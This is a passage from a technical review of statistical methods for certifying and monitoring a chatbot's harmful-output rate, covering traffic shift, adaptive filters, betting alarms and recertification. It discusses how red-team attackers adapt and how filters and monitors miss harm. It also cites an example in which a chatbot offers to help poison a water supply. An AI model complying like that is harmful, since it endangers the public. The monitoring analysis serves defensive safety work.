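Seegmiller and Preum read a small set of queries and found that later ones tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. The score for regions is surprisingly low. Heavy users often sent near-copies of one template, so a few of them could make two regions look very different even if most users in both asked similar things.

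Seegmiller and Preum also trained small models on queries and answers from one setting and tested them in another. A judge compared their answers with those of models trained on data from the test setting. Models trained only on earlier data lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on a different user group or region lost about 88% and won at most 2%. These results show that training data can go out of date or fit the wrong users, but the experiments didn't measure how much the harmful-output rate of one fixed model and prompt would change.

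*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) comes closer to answering this question because it kept each model fixed and varied the date of the test data. The study tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and answering questions about the news. The older a model's results were, the worse they predicted its score in the next period. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled as the results aged from one month to twelve.

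Thomas and colleagues found that using only the latest month's results gave errors about a fifth smaller than averaging all past months. With yearly results, the errors were about a third smaller. Scores didn't always change in the same direction. For two versions of GPT-5.6, they fell on newer scientific citations and rose on newer news questions. The study measured task performance, not harm in conversations, but its results are a reason to prefer recent calibration queries, even though discarding old ones leaves an operator with a smaller sample.

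The bound is even more likely to fail when the new inputs are of an entirely different kind. When Kotte applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another, the risk exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard cases because the risk on the new dataset was already above the limit before any answers were withheld.

### When the loss on a query stays the same

Most corrections assume covariate shift, in which the mix of queries changes but the expected loss on any given query doesn't. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to summarise doctors' notes but has graded summaries only from another hospital. The two hospitals may see different proportions of flu and heat exhaustion, but a good summary of a given note is the same at both.

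For a chatbot that answers single queries, the assumption is often reasonable. The query, prompt, model and temperature determine the probability of each output, and the judge then grades the output. If the operator keeps the prompt, model, temperature and judge fixed, the expected loss on a query doesn't depend on how many other people send it. In medicine, by contrast, the link between a symptom and a disease can change on its own.

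It isn't always possible to keep a model's answers, or the harm they do, fixed. Chatterji and colleagues mention that OpenAI occasionally updates ChatGPT's weights and system prompt. If the model searches the web, its answer depends on what it finds that day. If it remembers earlier conversations, the same query from different users can get different answers. The facts can also change, so advice to take a medicine becomes harmful if the manufacturer recalls that medicine.

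The assumption can also hold for single queries but fail for groups of them. Suppose half of the sensitive queries in the example are mild and lead to harm 5% of the time, while the other half are severe and lead to harm 35% of the time, for an average of 20%. If sensitive queries grow from 1% to 5% of traffic and all the added ones are severe, severe queries make up 4.5% of traffic and mild ones 0.5%. The harmful-output rate is then 1.7%, although no individual query has become riskier. An operator who sorted queries only into "sensitive" and "ordinary" would use the old 20% average and estimate 1.1%.

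### Correcting for a new mix

The crudest correction uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between any set of queries' probability under the old traffic and its probability under the new traffic. In the example, the sensitive queries have the largest difference, so the distance is 5% − 1% = 4%. Because every loss is between 0 and 1, the mean loss under a fixed prompt can't rise by more than this distance. The operator's upper bound therefore rises from 0.41% to 4.4%.

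This is far above the true rate of 1.1% because the correction assumes the worst case, in which every added query leads to harm and every query it replaces was harmless. By this argument, the operator could keep her certificate at 0.5% only if the distance were below 0.0009, meaning that fewer than one query in 1,000 had been replaced. Over the year that Chatterji and colleagues studied, the distance for ChatGPT was at least 0.20, because the share of messages unrelated to work rose by 20 percentage points.

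*Conformal Prediction beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar distance for prediction sets. The user gives each calibration point a weight before seeing the data, such as a higher weight for recent points. Coverage can then fall short of its target by at most a weighted average of distances, one for each calibration point. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the whole data set would change if that point and the new one swapped places. Old points from very different traffic add little to this limit if their weights are small. The user can apply the method without knowing how the traffic changed, but can't calculate the limit without knowing the distances.

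Low weights also reduce the effective sample size. If an operator collects 1,000 graded outputs a week for a long time and gives each week half the weight of the week after it, her weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 3,000 outputs.

An operator who knows how the mix has changed can do better. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration point by its probability in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. In the example, sensitive queries get a weight of 5%/1% = 5 and ordinary queries 95%/99%, or about 0.96. Suppose the 10,000 calibration queries included 100 sensitive ones, of which 20 led to harm, and 9,900 ordinary ones, of which 10 did. The weighted harmful-output rate is

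(5 × 20 + 0.96 × 10) / (5 × 100 + 0.96 × 9,900) = 1.1%,

which matches the new traffic.

Conformal risk control has a weighted version too. Its formula adds the next query's weight to the total loss instead of the usual 1. The filter may therefore be slightly stricter for a sensitive query, which counts as five possible harmful outputs, than for an ordinary one.

Reweighting reduces precision because the estimate depends mainly on the 100 sensitive queries. The 10,000 old outputs give about as precise an estimate as 2,100 outputs from the new traffic would. To get an upper bound that holds with high probability, the operator can divide the weighted losses by 5 so that they lie between 0 and 1, apply Hoeffding–Bentkus, and multiply the result by 5. This gives a bound of about 1.7%.

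In rejection sampling, the operator keeps each calibration query with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, and discards the rest. Here she keeps all 100 sensitive queries and about 19% of the ordinary ones, about 2,000 in total, or a fifth of her data. Sensitive queries make up 5% of what remains, as in the new traffic, so she can apply any of the usual bounds. With 22 harmful outputs in 2,000, the exact binomial bound is about 1.6%.

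When the operator can sort queries into a few groups, she can also bound the harm rate in each group separately. If she uses half of δ for each, the upper bounds are 29.2% for sensitive queries and 0.19% for ordinary ones. When 5% of queries are sensitive, the bound on the overall harm rate is 5% × 29.2% + 95% × 0.19%, or about 1.6%. Both group bounds hold for any mix of queries as long as the harm rate within each group stays the same, so she can state in advance how much the mix can change before her certificate no longer applies. With a limit of 1% on the overall harm rate, the certificate would cover any mix with up to 2.8% sensitive queries.

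| Correction | Upper bound on the new rate | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total-variation distance | 4.4% | the size of the change |
| Reweighting | 1.7% | a weight for each query |
| Rejection sampling | 1.6% | a weight for each query |
| Separate bounds for each group | 1.6% | the new share of each group |
| 2,000 new queries | 1.6% | 2,000 new grades |

The option in the last row is often the best, because an operator who has new queries can run her prompt on them and have the judge grade the outputs. In many applications of these methods, new correct answers are expensive or arrive late, so old ones are worth saving. For prompts, reweighting is most useful when the grades come from people and she can't afford more of them.

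If she can grade more queries, she should choose sensitive ones. Suppose she grades another 900 and finds that 200 of the 1,000 sensitive queries she has now graded lead to harm. Her combined bound falls to about 1.3%, as low as it would be if she graded 10,000 random queries from the new traffic.

In practice, she has to estimate the weights, commonly by training a classifier to tell old queries from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If it correctly gives sensitive queries a probability of 5/6 of being new, their weight is 5/6 divided by 1/6, or 5. This requires no grades, but it does require a fair sample of the new queries, so she can correct for a change only after it has happened. To detect a change, she has to monitor the traffic during use.

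None of these weights help with queries that were absent from the old traffic. Their old probability was zero, so their weight would be infinite, and the operator has no losses to multiply by it. If 1% of the new traffic is of an unknown kind, she can only assume the maximum loss on those queries and add a full percentage point to her bound. Rare queries cause a milder form of the same problem. If one kind of query has become 500 times more common, rejection sampling keeps only about 20 of her 10,000 outputs.

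### A test on hostile queries

Zollo and colleagues extended rejection sampling to estimated weights and to quantile bounds. They tested it on an extreme change, from ordinary queries to hostile ones. The method has four steps:

1. A classifier that separates old queries from new ones is used to compute an interval for each weight. All the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ_w, where δ_w is a second failure probability.
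2. The operator applies rejection sampling, using the midpoint of each interval as the weight.
3. She computes a quantile band from the losses that remain.
4. She lowers every floor in the band to allow for errors in the weights.

If ε is the width of the widest interval, and is below 1, the corrected floor is

max(floor − ε/(1 − ε), 0).

The paper's appendix prints "min" instead of "max" in both the algorithm and the lemma that justifies it. With "min", the corrected floor could never be above zero. It would still be valid, since no share of traffic is negative, but it would be uninformative. The proof shows that the shares under the estimated and true weights differ by at most ε/(1 − ε), which supports "max".

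The correction lowers every floor by the same amount, so it matters most at the top of the distribution. With ε = 0.1, the operator subtracts 0.11 and has no useful bound above the 89th percentile. She can still bound the median if ε is below 1/3 and she has enough data. But to certify a harmful-output rate of 0.5%, she would need ε below 0.005, even for weights as large as 5, which makes the method poorly suited to rare harm. The weight intervals also depend on an assumption about how smoothly the two distributions vary, so the result isn't entirely distribution-free.

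In the experiment, the old traffic was 40,000 scored queries from the Anthropic dataset that Zollo and colleagues had used to choose a chatbot prompt. The new traffic was 38,961 unscored queries from Anthropic's red-team dataset, in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. Zollo and colleagues used 8,000 queries to train the classifier and the rest to compute a bound on median toxicity under one fixed prompt. With δ and δ_w both set to 5%, the bound holds with 90% probability.

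| Median toxicity on hostile queries | Score |
|---|---|
| Bound from ordinary queries, uncorrected | 0.00078 |
| Bound after correction | 0.01541 |
| Observed on separate test queries | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound failed and the corrected one held, as the theory predicts. But the observed value exceeded the uncorrected bound by only 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the corrected bound was nearly 19 times the observed value. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected bound isn't very tight, but point out that it would still be low enough to certify a median of at most 0.025.

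Using the median is the more important weakness. Up to half of the outputs could have a toxicity of 1 without changing it. The observed median on purely hostile queries was close to the bound for ordinary queries, but this may only be because the median is barely affected by the outputs an operator worries about.

The scores come from Detoxify, which rates only the wording of an answer. In one appendix example, a user asks how to poison a large water supply, and the chatbot offers to help and asks what kind of poisoning the user has in mind. This reply contains no insults or obscenities, so Detoxify could well give it a low score.

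Zollo and colleagues explain that hostile queries may lack scores because grading is expensive or the material is too objectionable to show to graders. In this experiment, Detoxify could score the outputs automatically, and must have done so for the test queries. An operator with such a scorer could calibrate directly on hostile queries and wouldn't need to correct for a change in traffic.

Even if every response is graded correctly, a fixed set of hostile queries doesn't represent future attackers. Zollo and colleagues observe that an attack everyone could easily anticipate would hardly be an attack. The people who wrote the red-team queries were attacking other models, under other prompts. A real attacker can see how this chatbot responds, drop what fails and repeat what works, so a low average loss on the fixed set gives little protection. If each new attempt has an independent 0.1% chance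 of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then send the successful query as often as they like.

An operator can account for some of this adaptation by treating each attacker as one observation. Suppose she recruits 59 people at random from some group, gives each a day to attack the chatbot in any way they like, and none succeeds. She can then conclude, at δ = 5%, that at most 5% of people in that group would succeed in a day. This result covers attackers who learn from their failures, but not people who have more skill or time than that group or who share their discoveries.

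### Traffic that responds to the prompt

An operator can test a new prompt before launch by running it on the first query in each logged conversation and grading the outputs. The user wrote that query before seeing any output in the conversation, so the test is sound as long as the new prompt won't change who uses the product or how they start conversations.

It isn't sound for later queries, which users wrote in response to answers given under the old prompt. If she keeps the old answers and generates only the last one, she is testing the new prompt on conversations it might never have produced. If she regenerates every answer but keeps the users' old messages, those messages may no longer fit the answers. For example, a user who wrote "thanks, that's clear" after a full answer would be unlikely to write it after a refusal.

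This mismatch can hide harm. Suppose the old prompt answered sensitive queries and the new one refuses them all at first. Users in the old conversations had no reason to rephrase their requests, so the replay shows no harm. In real use, 40% of the refused users might rephrase and try again, and a quarter of those might succeed. The new prompt would then lead to harm in 10% of sensitive conversations. A second language model could play the user and react to the new answers, but the bound would then cover simulated users, who may give up after fewer or more attempts than real ones.

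Statisticians call a system performative when its use changes the data on which it is judged. For example, a bank's lending rules affect how people spend and borrow, which changes the data the bank uses to predict defaults. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended high-probability risk control to performative systems with a single adjustable setting, such as the strictness of a filter.

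Their procedure starts at a setting that is certain to be safe and loosens it step by step. At each step, the operator draws fresh data from the traffic that arrives under the current setting. She may move to a looser setting if

average loss at the looser setting + margin for sampling error + τ × size of the step ≤ α.

The last term accounts for the step's effect on the traffic, and τ is the largest effect she expects per unit of change. She stops when the next step would be too small to be worth taking. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting she used was within the limit.

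Suppose strictness runs from 1, where the filter withholds everything, to 0, and the current setting is 0.5. The limit is 2%, the sampling margin is 0.5% and τ is 0.05. On the latest data, a strictness of 0.4 would give an average loss of 0.8%. The total is 0.8% + 0.5% + 0.05 × 0.1, or 1.8%, so she may loosen the filter to 0.4. At 0.3 the average loss would be 1.0% and the total 2.5%, so she can't go that far in one step. She has to deploy at 0.4 first and see what traffic arrives.

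The guarantee holds only if τ is large enough. Li and colleagues assume that a small change in the setting has a correspondingly small effect on the distribution of losses. They acknowledge that the size of this effect is usually unknown and suggest estimating it from knowledge of the problem. Attackers could easily violate the assumption, since many of them might arrive at once if word spread that a chatbot had relaxed its filter slightly. Li and colleagues tested the method on predicting credit defaults, where such a sudden response seems less likely. A chatbot operator would also need a different starting point, since a chatbot that withholds every answer would have no users to learn from.

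The procedure doesn't carry over directly to a choice among prompts, because there is no obvious way to measure the size of a step from one prompt to another, and changing a single sentence can have a large effect. But the operator can collect fresh data under each prompt she deploys. She could give the new prompt to a random 1% of users, draw one conversation from each, and count it as harmful if any answer in it is harmful. The sample would then include how users respond to the new answers.

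Such a trial exposes real users to an uncertified prompt, and it takes time. If the product has 50,000 conversations a day, each with a different user, the trial yields 500 a day, so a sample of 10,000 takes 20 days. The sample also includes only people who already use the product, so if the new prompt later attracts a different audience, the operator will need a new sample from that audience.

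## Can the guarantee be kept up after deployment?

A certificate applies to one prompt, one model and the traffic at the time of the test, and all three can change once the product is live. An operator can respond by continually adjusting a control, such as a filter, as graded outputs come in. Alternatively, she can leave the system alone, keep testing whether the rate of harm has passed her limit, and stop relying on the certificate if the test raises an alarm.

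### Adjusting a filter as grades arrive

The best-known method of adjustment comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They designed it for prediction sets. After a set misses the right answer, the method makes the next sets larger, and after each success it makes them slightly smaller. The same rule can control a filter that withholds every output with a danger score above a cut-off. After each query, the operator sets

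new cut-off = old cut-off + γ(α − loss),

where the loss is 1 if the system released a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 2% and γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès used, a harmful release lowers the cut-off by 0.0049 and any other result raises it by 0.0001.

Adding up these steps over T queries gives

last cut-off − first cut-off = γ(αT − total loss),

and therefore

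average loss = α + (first cut-off − last cut-off)/(γT).

The last cut-off can't be below −γ, because once the cut-off is negative, the filter withholds everything, the loss is 0 and the cut-off rises again. The average loss is therefore at most α + (first cut-off + γ)/(γT). If the operator starts at 0.8, the average loss can exceed 2% by at most 1.6 percentage points after 10,000 queries and 0.016 points after a million. This bound holds for any traffic, even if attackers choose the queries.

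For a filter, the original rule needs a cap of 1 on the cut-off, the value at which the filter releases everything. Without the cap, the cut-off will keep rising past 1 if most outputs are harmless. After 100,000 harmless outputs it would be nearly 11, and about 2,000 harmful releases would have to follow before the filter withheld anything. The cap doesn't weaken the upper limit on the average loss.

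Even with the cap, the filter can release many harmful outputs in a row while the long-run average stays good. Suppose attackers find a wording that leads to harmful outputs with danger scores of only 0.3. If the cut-off starts at 1, it drops below 0.3 only after the filter has released 143 of them. If the scores are close to 0, the filter could release 200 harmful outputs in a row. If 10,000 harmless ones came before them, the average would still be just under 2%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream.

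A larger step size shortens the bad stretches but makes the filter swing between too loose and too strict. Gibbs and Candès found that a step size of 0.005 worked well for predicting how much share prices would fluctuate. They aimed for 90% coverage and measured it over moving two-year windows. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the variation expected from chance, while a fixed level failed badly at times, as with Fannie Mae shares in 2008. Their main figure shows four stocks on which the fixed level clearly failed, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight they examined.

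In that experiment, the market revealed the right answer every day. An operator with 50,000 queries a day would need 50,000 grades a day. If the judge grades a random 1% and the operator updates the cut-off only on those, the bound on the expected excess rises from about 200 harmful outputs to about 20,000. A classifier could grade everything, but the guarantee would cover only the classifier's scores.

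Like conformal risk control, the method needs a setting that is sure to be safe, and it adjusts the control in small steps. A list of prompts usually has no such setting and can't be adjusted gradually, so an operator who can only choose among prompts usually can't use the method.

### Kotte's transfer experiment

Kotte also tried adaptive thresholds for withholding uncertain answers. In the hardest test, the threshold came from one dataset and the queries from another, such as news articles followed by social media posts. The limit on risk among released answers was 10%. At each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, the adaptive method exceeded this limit on 14 of 16 transfers, no better than the static threshold. The few runs that met the limit released almost no answers.

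Much of this failure was unavoidable. The base risk on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so any method would have had to withhold a large share of the answers. The adaptive method also controls the average over all queries, not just the answered ones, so it could meet its own target and still miss the target for answered queries.

The update also seems to have the wrong sign. Kotte's system releases answers that score at or above the threshold, and the printed rule lowers the threshold after a bad answer, which releases more. The results fit this reading, since in six transfers the adaptive method withheld at most 5% of answers although the risk among those it released was 48% to 64%. With the correct sign, it should have withheld far more. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about adaptive conformal inference, though even a correct version couldn't have overcome such high base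 risks.

Adaptation did much better under gradual change. When Kotte split datasets by their order, which for the news articles was publication date, the static threshold exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 configurations and the adaptive one in 1 of 25. When Kotte made the data harder by repeating high-risk examples, the static threshold's violation rate rose from 8% to 56%, while the adaptive one's stayed below 12%. These figures come from what Kotte calls the original run, which may not have used the update as printed.

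The adaptive method learns only from answers it has released, which is a weakness under any kind of change. Suppose a filter withholds outputs scoring above 0.6, and those scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 become harmful. The operator gets no grades for these outputs because the filter withholds them all. Everything below the cut-off is still harmless, so the method raises the cut-off, and the operator discovers the change only after the filter releases harmful outputs to users. She would know beforehand if the judge also graded withheld outputs. A chatbot operator can have them graded because the model has already written them, but not if her grades come from users' complaints.

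Kotte also tested a monitor that uses grades for withheld answers. For each possible threshold, it computes an anytime-valid upper bound on the average loss of answers scoring above that threshold, and it releases answers only at thresholds where the bound is within the limit. It stayed within the limit on all 16 transfers. According to the paper's abstract, it certified none of them, which suggests that it withheld nearly everything. On easier data, it released 65% to 97% of answers.

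Kotte concludes that the guarantee depends on full feedback, and offers a proof that a method learning only from released answers can't guarantee the limit under arbitrary change unless it releases nothing. In the proof, an opponent makes the first released answer wrong, so the error rate starts at 100%. But the same opponent would defeat a method with full feedback, including Kotte's monitor, because a grade arrives only after the decision to release. Full feedback reduces the harm done while the method learns, but it can't protect against a change that begins with the next answer.

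### Betting that the certificate has failed

To build an alarm, the operator can turn the betting test around, so that her wealth grows when losses exceed the limit. Each graded output multiplies it by

1 + κ(loss − α),

with a stake κ between 0 and 1/α. If the risk never exceeds α, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 5%, she sounds the alarm when her wealth reaches 20, however often she checks.

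Suppose her limit is 1% and the harmful-output rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The best stake for detecting this is about 1.01, at which a harmful output doubles her wealth and a harmless one reduces it by about 1%. Her wealth then grows by an average factor of e^0.0039 per output. Dividing ln 20, which is about 3.0, by 0.0039 gives an average of about 770 graded outputs to reach 20. The average is closer to 820 because the last doubling usually takes her past 20. If the judge grades 1% of conversations, with one output from each, 770 grades correspond to 77,000 conversations. By then, users have received about 770 more harmful outputs than the limit allows.

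The delay depends heavily on the size of the rise. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports the same for its own method. The table uses the best stake for each new rate and ignores the overshoot.

| New rate, with a limit of 1% | Graded outputs needed on average | Conversations if 1% are graded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 15,800 | 1,580,000 |
| 2% | 770 | 77,000 |
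| 5% | 73 | 7,300 |
| 10% | 21 | 2,100 |

She doesn't know the new rate in advance, but she can divide her starting wealth among five stakes suited to different rates. If one of them is the best stake for a doubled rate, she needs roughly 1,200 graded outputs instead of 770.

The certificate was issued on strong evidence that the rate was within the limit. The absence of an alarm doesn't provide such evidence, because the alarm goes off only when there is strong evidence that the rate is above the limit. At 50,000 conversations a day, a rate of 1.2% could go undetected for a month.

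The alarm also takes longer if the rate has been steady for a long time before it rises. At a steady rate of 1%, the stake for detecting a doubling reduces her wealth to about 0.04 after 1,000 graded outputs. If the rate then doubles, she needs about 800 more outputs to get back to 1.

### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a way to restart the test. The operator starts a new test at every output and raises the alarm when any test reaches the threshold. This avoids the long recovery but weakens the guarantee. With a threshold of 20, a false alarm could come after only 20 outputs on average. To guarantee an average of at least 100,000 graded outputs before a false alarm, which is 200 days at 500 a day, the operator must set the threshold at a wealth of 100,000. Detecting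 a doubling then takes about 3,000 graded outputs, or six days.

Their main method compares an upper bound on the risk, computed before deployment, with an anytime-valid lower bound on the live risk, computed afterwards. The operator raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. She can also compare the lower bound with a fixed limit. Grades may arrive late or cover only some of the outputs, but the graded outputs should be a random sample if they are to represent all traffic.

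When traffic keeps changing, their method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which can hide a recent rise. If the rate is 0.5% for 100 days and then jumps to 2%, the average takes another 50 days to reach 1%. An alarm from the reversed bet, by contrast, is evidence that the risk exceeded the limit at some point, even if the average since launch is still low.

Podkopaev and Ramdas want an alarm only for changes that raise the risk. In one experiment, they trained a network to read handwritten digits and set the alarm for a rise of 10 percentage points in its error rate. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the image was consistently harmful, although they considered it arguably the mildest to the human eye. A test for any change would have reacted to harmless distortions too.

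### Monitoring with few human grades

Collecting human grades is the most demanding part of running an alarm, and recent work tries to reduce the number needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas with prediction-powered inference. At each step in its experiments, the monitor received one example with a correct label and 15 with labels from another model. The limit on false alarms holds however poor the other model's labels are.

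In one test, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, answered questions that became harder from step 200, and its average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, a delay of about 220 steps. A monitor using only correct labels raised it at about step 530, a delay of about 250 steps. The alarm came earlier with better labelling models, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest model.

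This saving is modest, and it would probably be smaller for harm, because the model in the test made many mistakes and machine grades are less useful when failures are rare. Zhang and colleagues also generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. But a monitor that used no correct labels did worse in a similar test on images, raising no alarm during the whole period.

An operator can also choose which outputs to grade. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports accurate risk estimates for language models from labels chosen this way. If she grades suspicious outputs more often than others, she has to divide each loss by the output's chance of selection, or the estimated rate will be too high.

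*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests monitors that track a safety classifier's score during a single conversation or answer. All kept false alarms within the chosen limit, but how much harm they detected depended strongly on whether the classifier had been trained for that task. Such a monitor can prevent harm straight away, but a limit on false alarms does not bound how much harm it misses.

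### Changes that end a certificate

An operator who knows that something has changed shouldn't wait for an alarm. If she edits the prompt or the provider replaces the model, she has a new system that nobody has certified.

This applies to small edits too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewriting a query, even without hostile intent, can change the probability of harmful output by several orders of magnitude. The study varied queries, not system prompts, but the model processes both as text, so an operator has little reason to assume that changing one sentence of her prompt is safe.

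A provider may also update the model behind an interface without telling anyone. If the provider offers a fixed version, the operator should use it. Otherwise she can run the same few hundred queries every day and check whether the share of refusals or the length of the answers has changed. This check needs no human grades, because any clear change is enough to void the certificate. The check could still miss an update that affects only rare queries.

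After a model update, a deployer can often reuse her old calibration queries, but she has to run the new model on them and grade its outputs. Unless the provider trained the new model on her logged traffic, it is as independent of those queries as the old model was. She also needs new queries if her traffic has changed or if she revised the prompt after reading the old outputs.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) gives a method for a related problem, deciding whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within a chosen tolerance. The method uses an automatic judge to choose which outputs people should label and to make the estimate more precise, and the developer can stop testing as soon as the answer is clear. As with TRUST, small losses within the tolerance can add up over many updates, so passing this test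 doesn't replace a certificate.

### A routine for recertification

Suppose an operator expects to issue 12 certificates in a year and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is false. She can divide that 5%, δ, equally among them, which gives each about 0.42%. If she doesn't know how many she will need, she can halve the share each time, as for repeated revisions of a prompt. Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer a series that shrinks more slowly, in which the i-th test gets 6δ/(π²i²). That is 3.0% for the first, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third. The table shows how many harmful outputs she can allow in 1,000 at a limit of 2%.

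| Certificate | Halving | 6δ/(π²i²) | Twelve equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Fourth | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Twelfth | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Failed tests use up their shares too. With equal shares and 1,000 queries, a prompt with a true harmful-output rate of 1% would pass only about a third of the time. With 2,000 queries, she could allow 23 harmful outputs, and the prompt would pass nearly 80% of the time, about as often as with a single certificate and 1,000 queries.

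A routine for a product with 50,000 conversations a day could then look like this:

1. Before launch, she tests the final prompt on 2,000 fresh queries.
2. After launch, the judge grades one output from each of a random 1% of conversations, or 500 a day, and she bets against the limit with these grades.
3. Before she changes the prompt, the model or its settings, she tests the new version on 2,000 queries with the next share of δ.
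4. Every three months, she recertifies the unchanged system on recent traffic. Four days of monitoring already provide 2,000 graded outputs, so this costs nothing extra if she picks the days in advance.
5. After an alarm, she makes the filter stricter or withdraws the feature until a new version passes.

Certificates for the launch, eight changes and three scheduled renewals take 18,000 grades a year beyond those from monitoring. Monitoring takes 182,500 grades a year, which is more than eight hours of work a day at one minute per grade. She could reduce this work by grading only 0.1% of conversations, but if the rate of harmful outputs then doubled from the 1% limit to 2%, about 770,000 conversations would pass before an alarm. Those conversations would include 7,700 more harmful outputs than the limit allows.

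She can shorten this delay by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary test but doesn't make any certificate false, so its probability doesn't have to count toward the 5%. If she allows a 20% chance of a false alarm, her wealth has to reach only 5, and detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 410 graded outputs instead of 770, again ignoring the overshoot.
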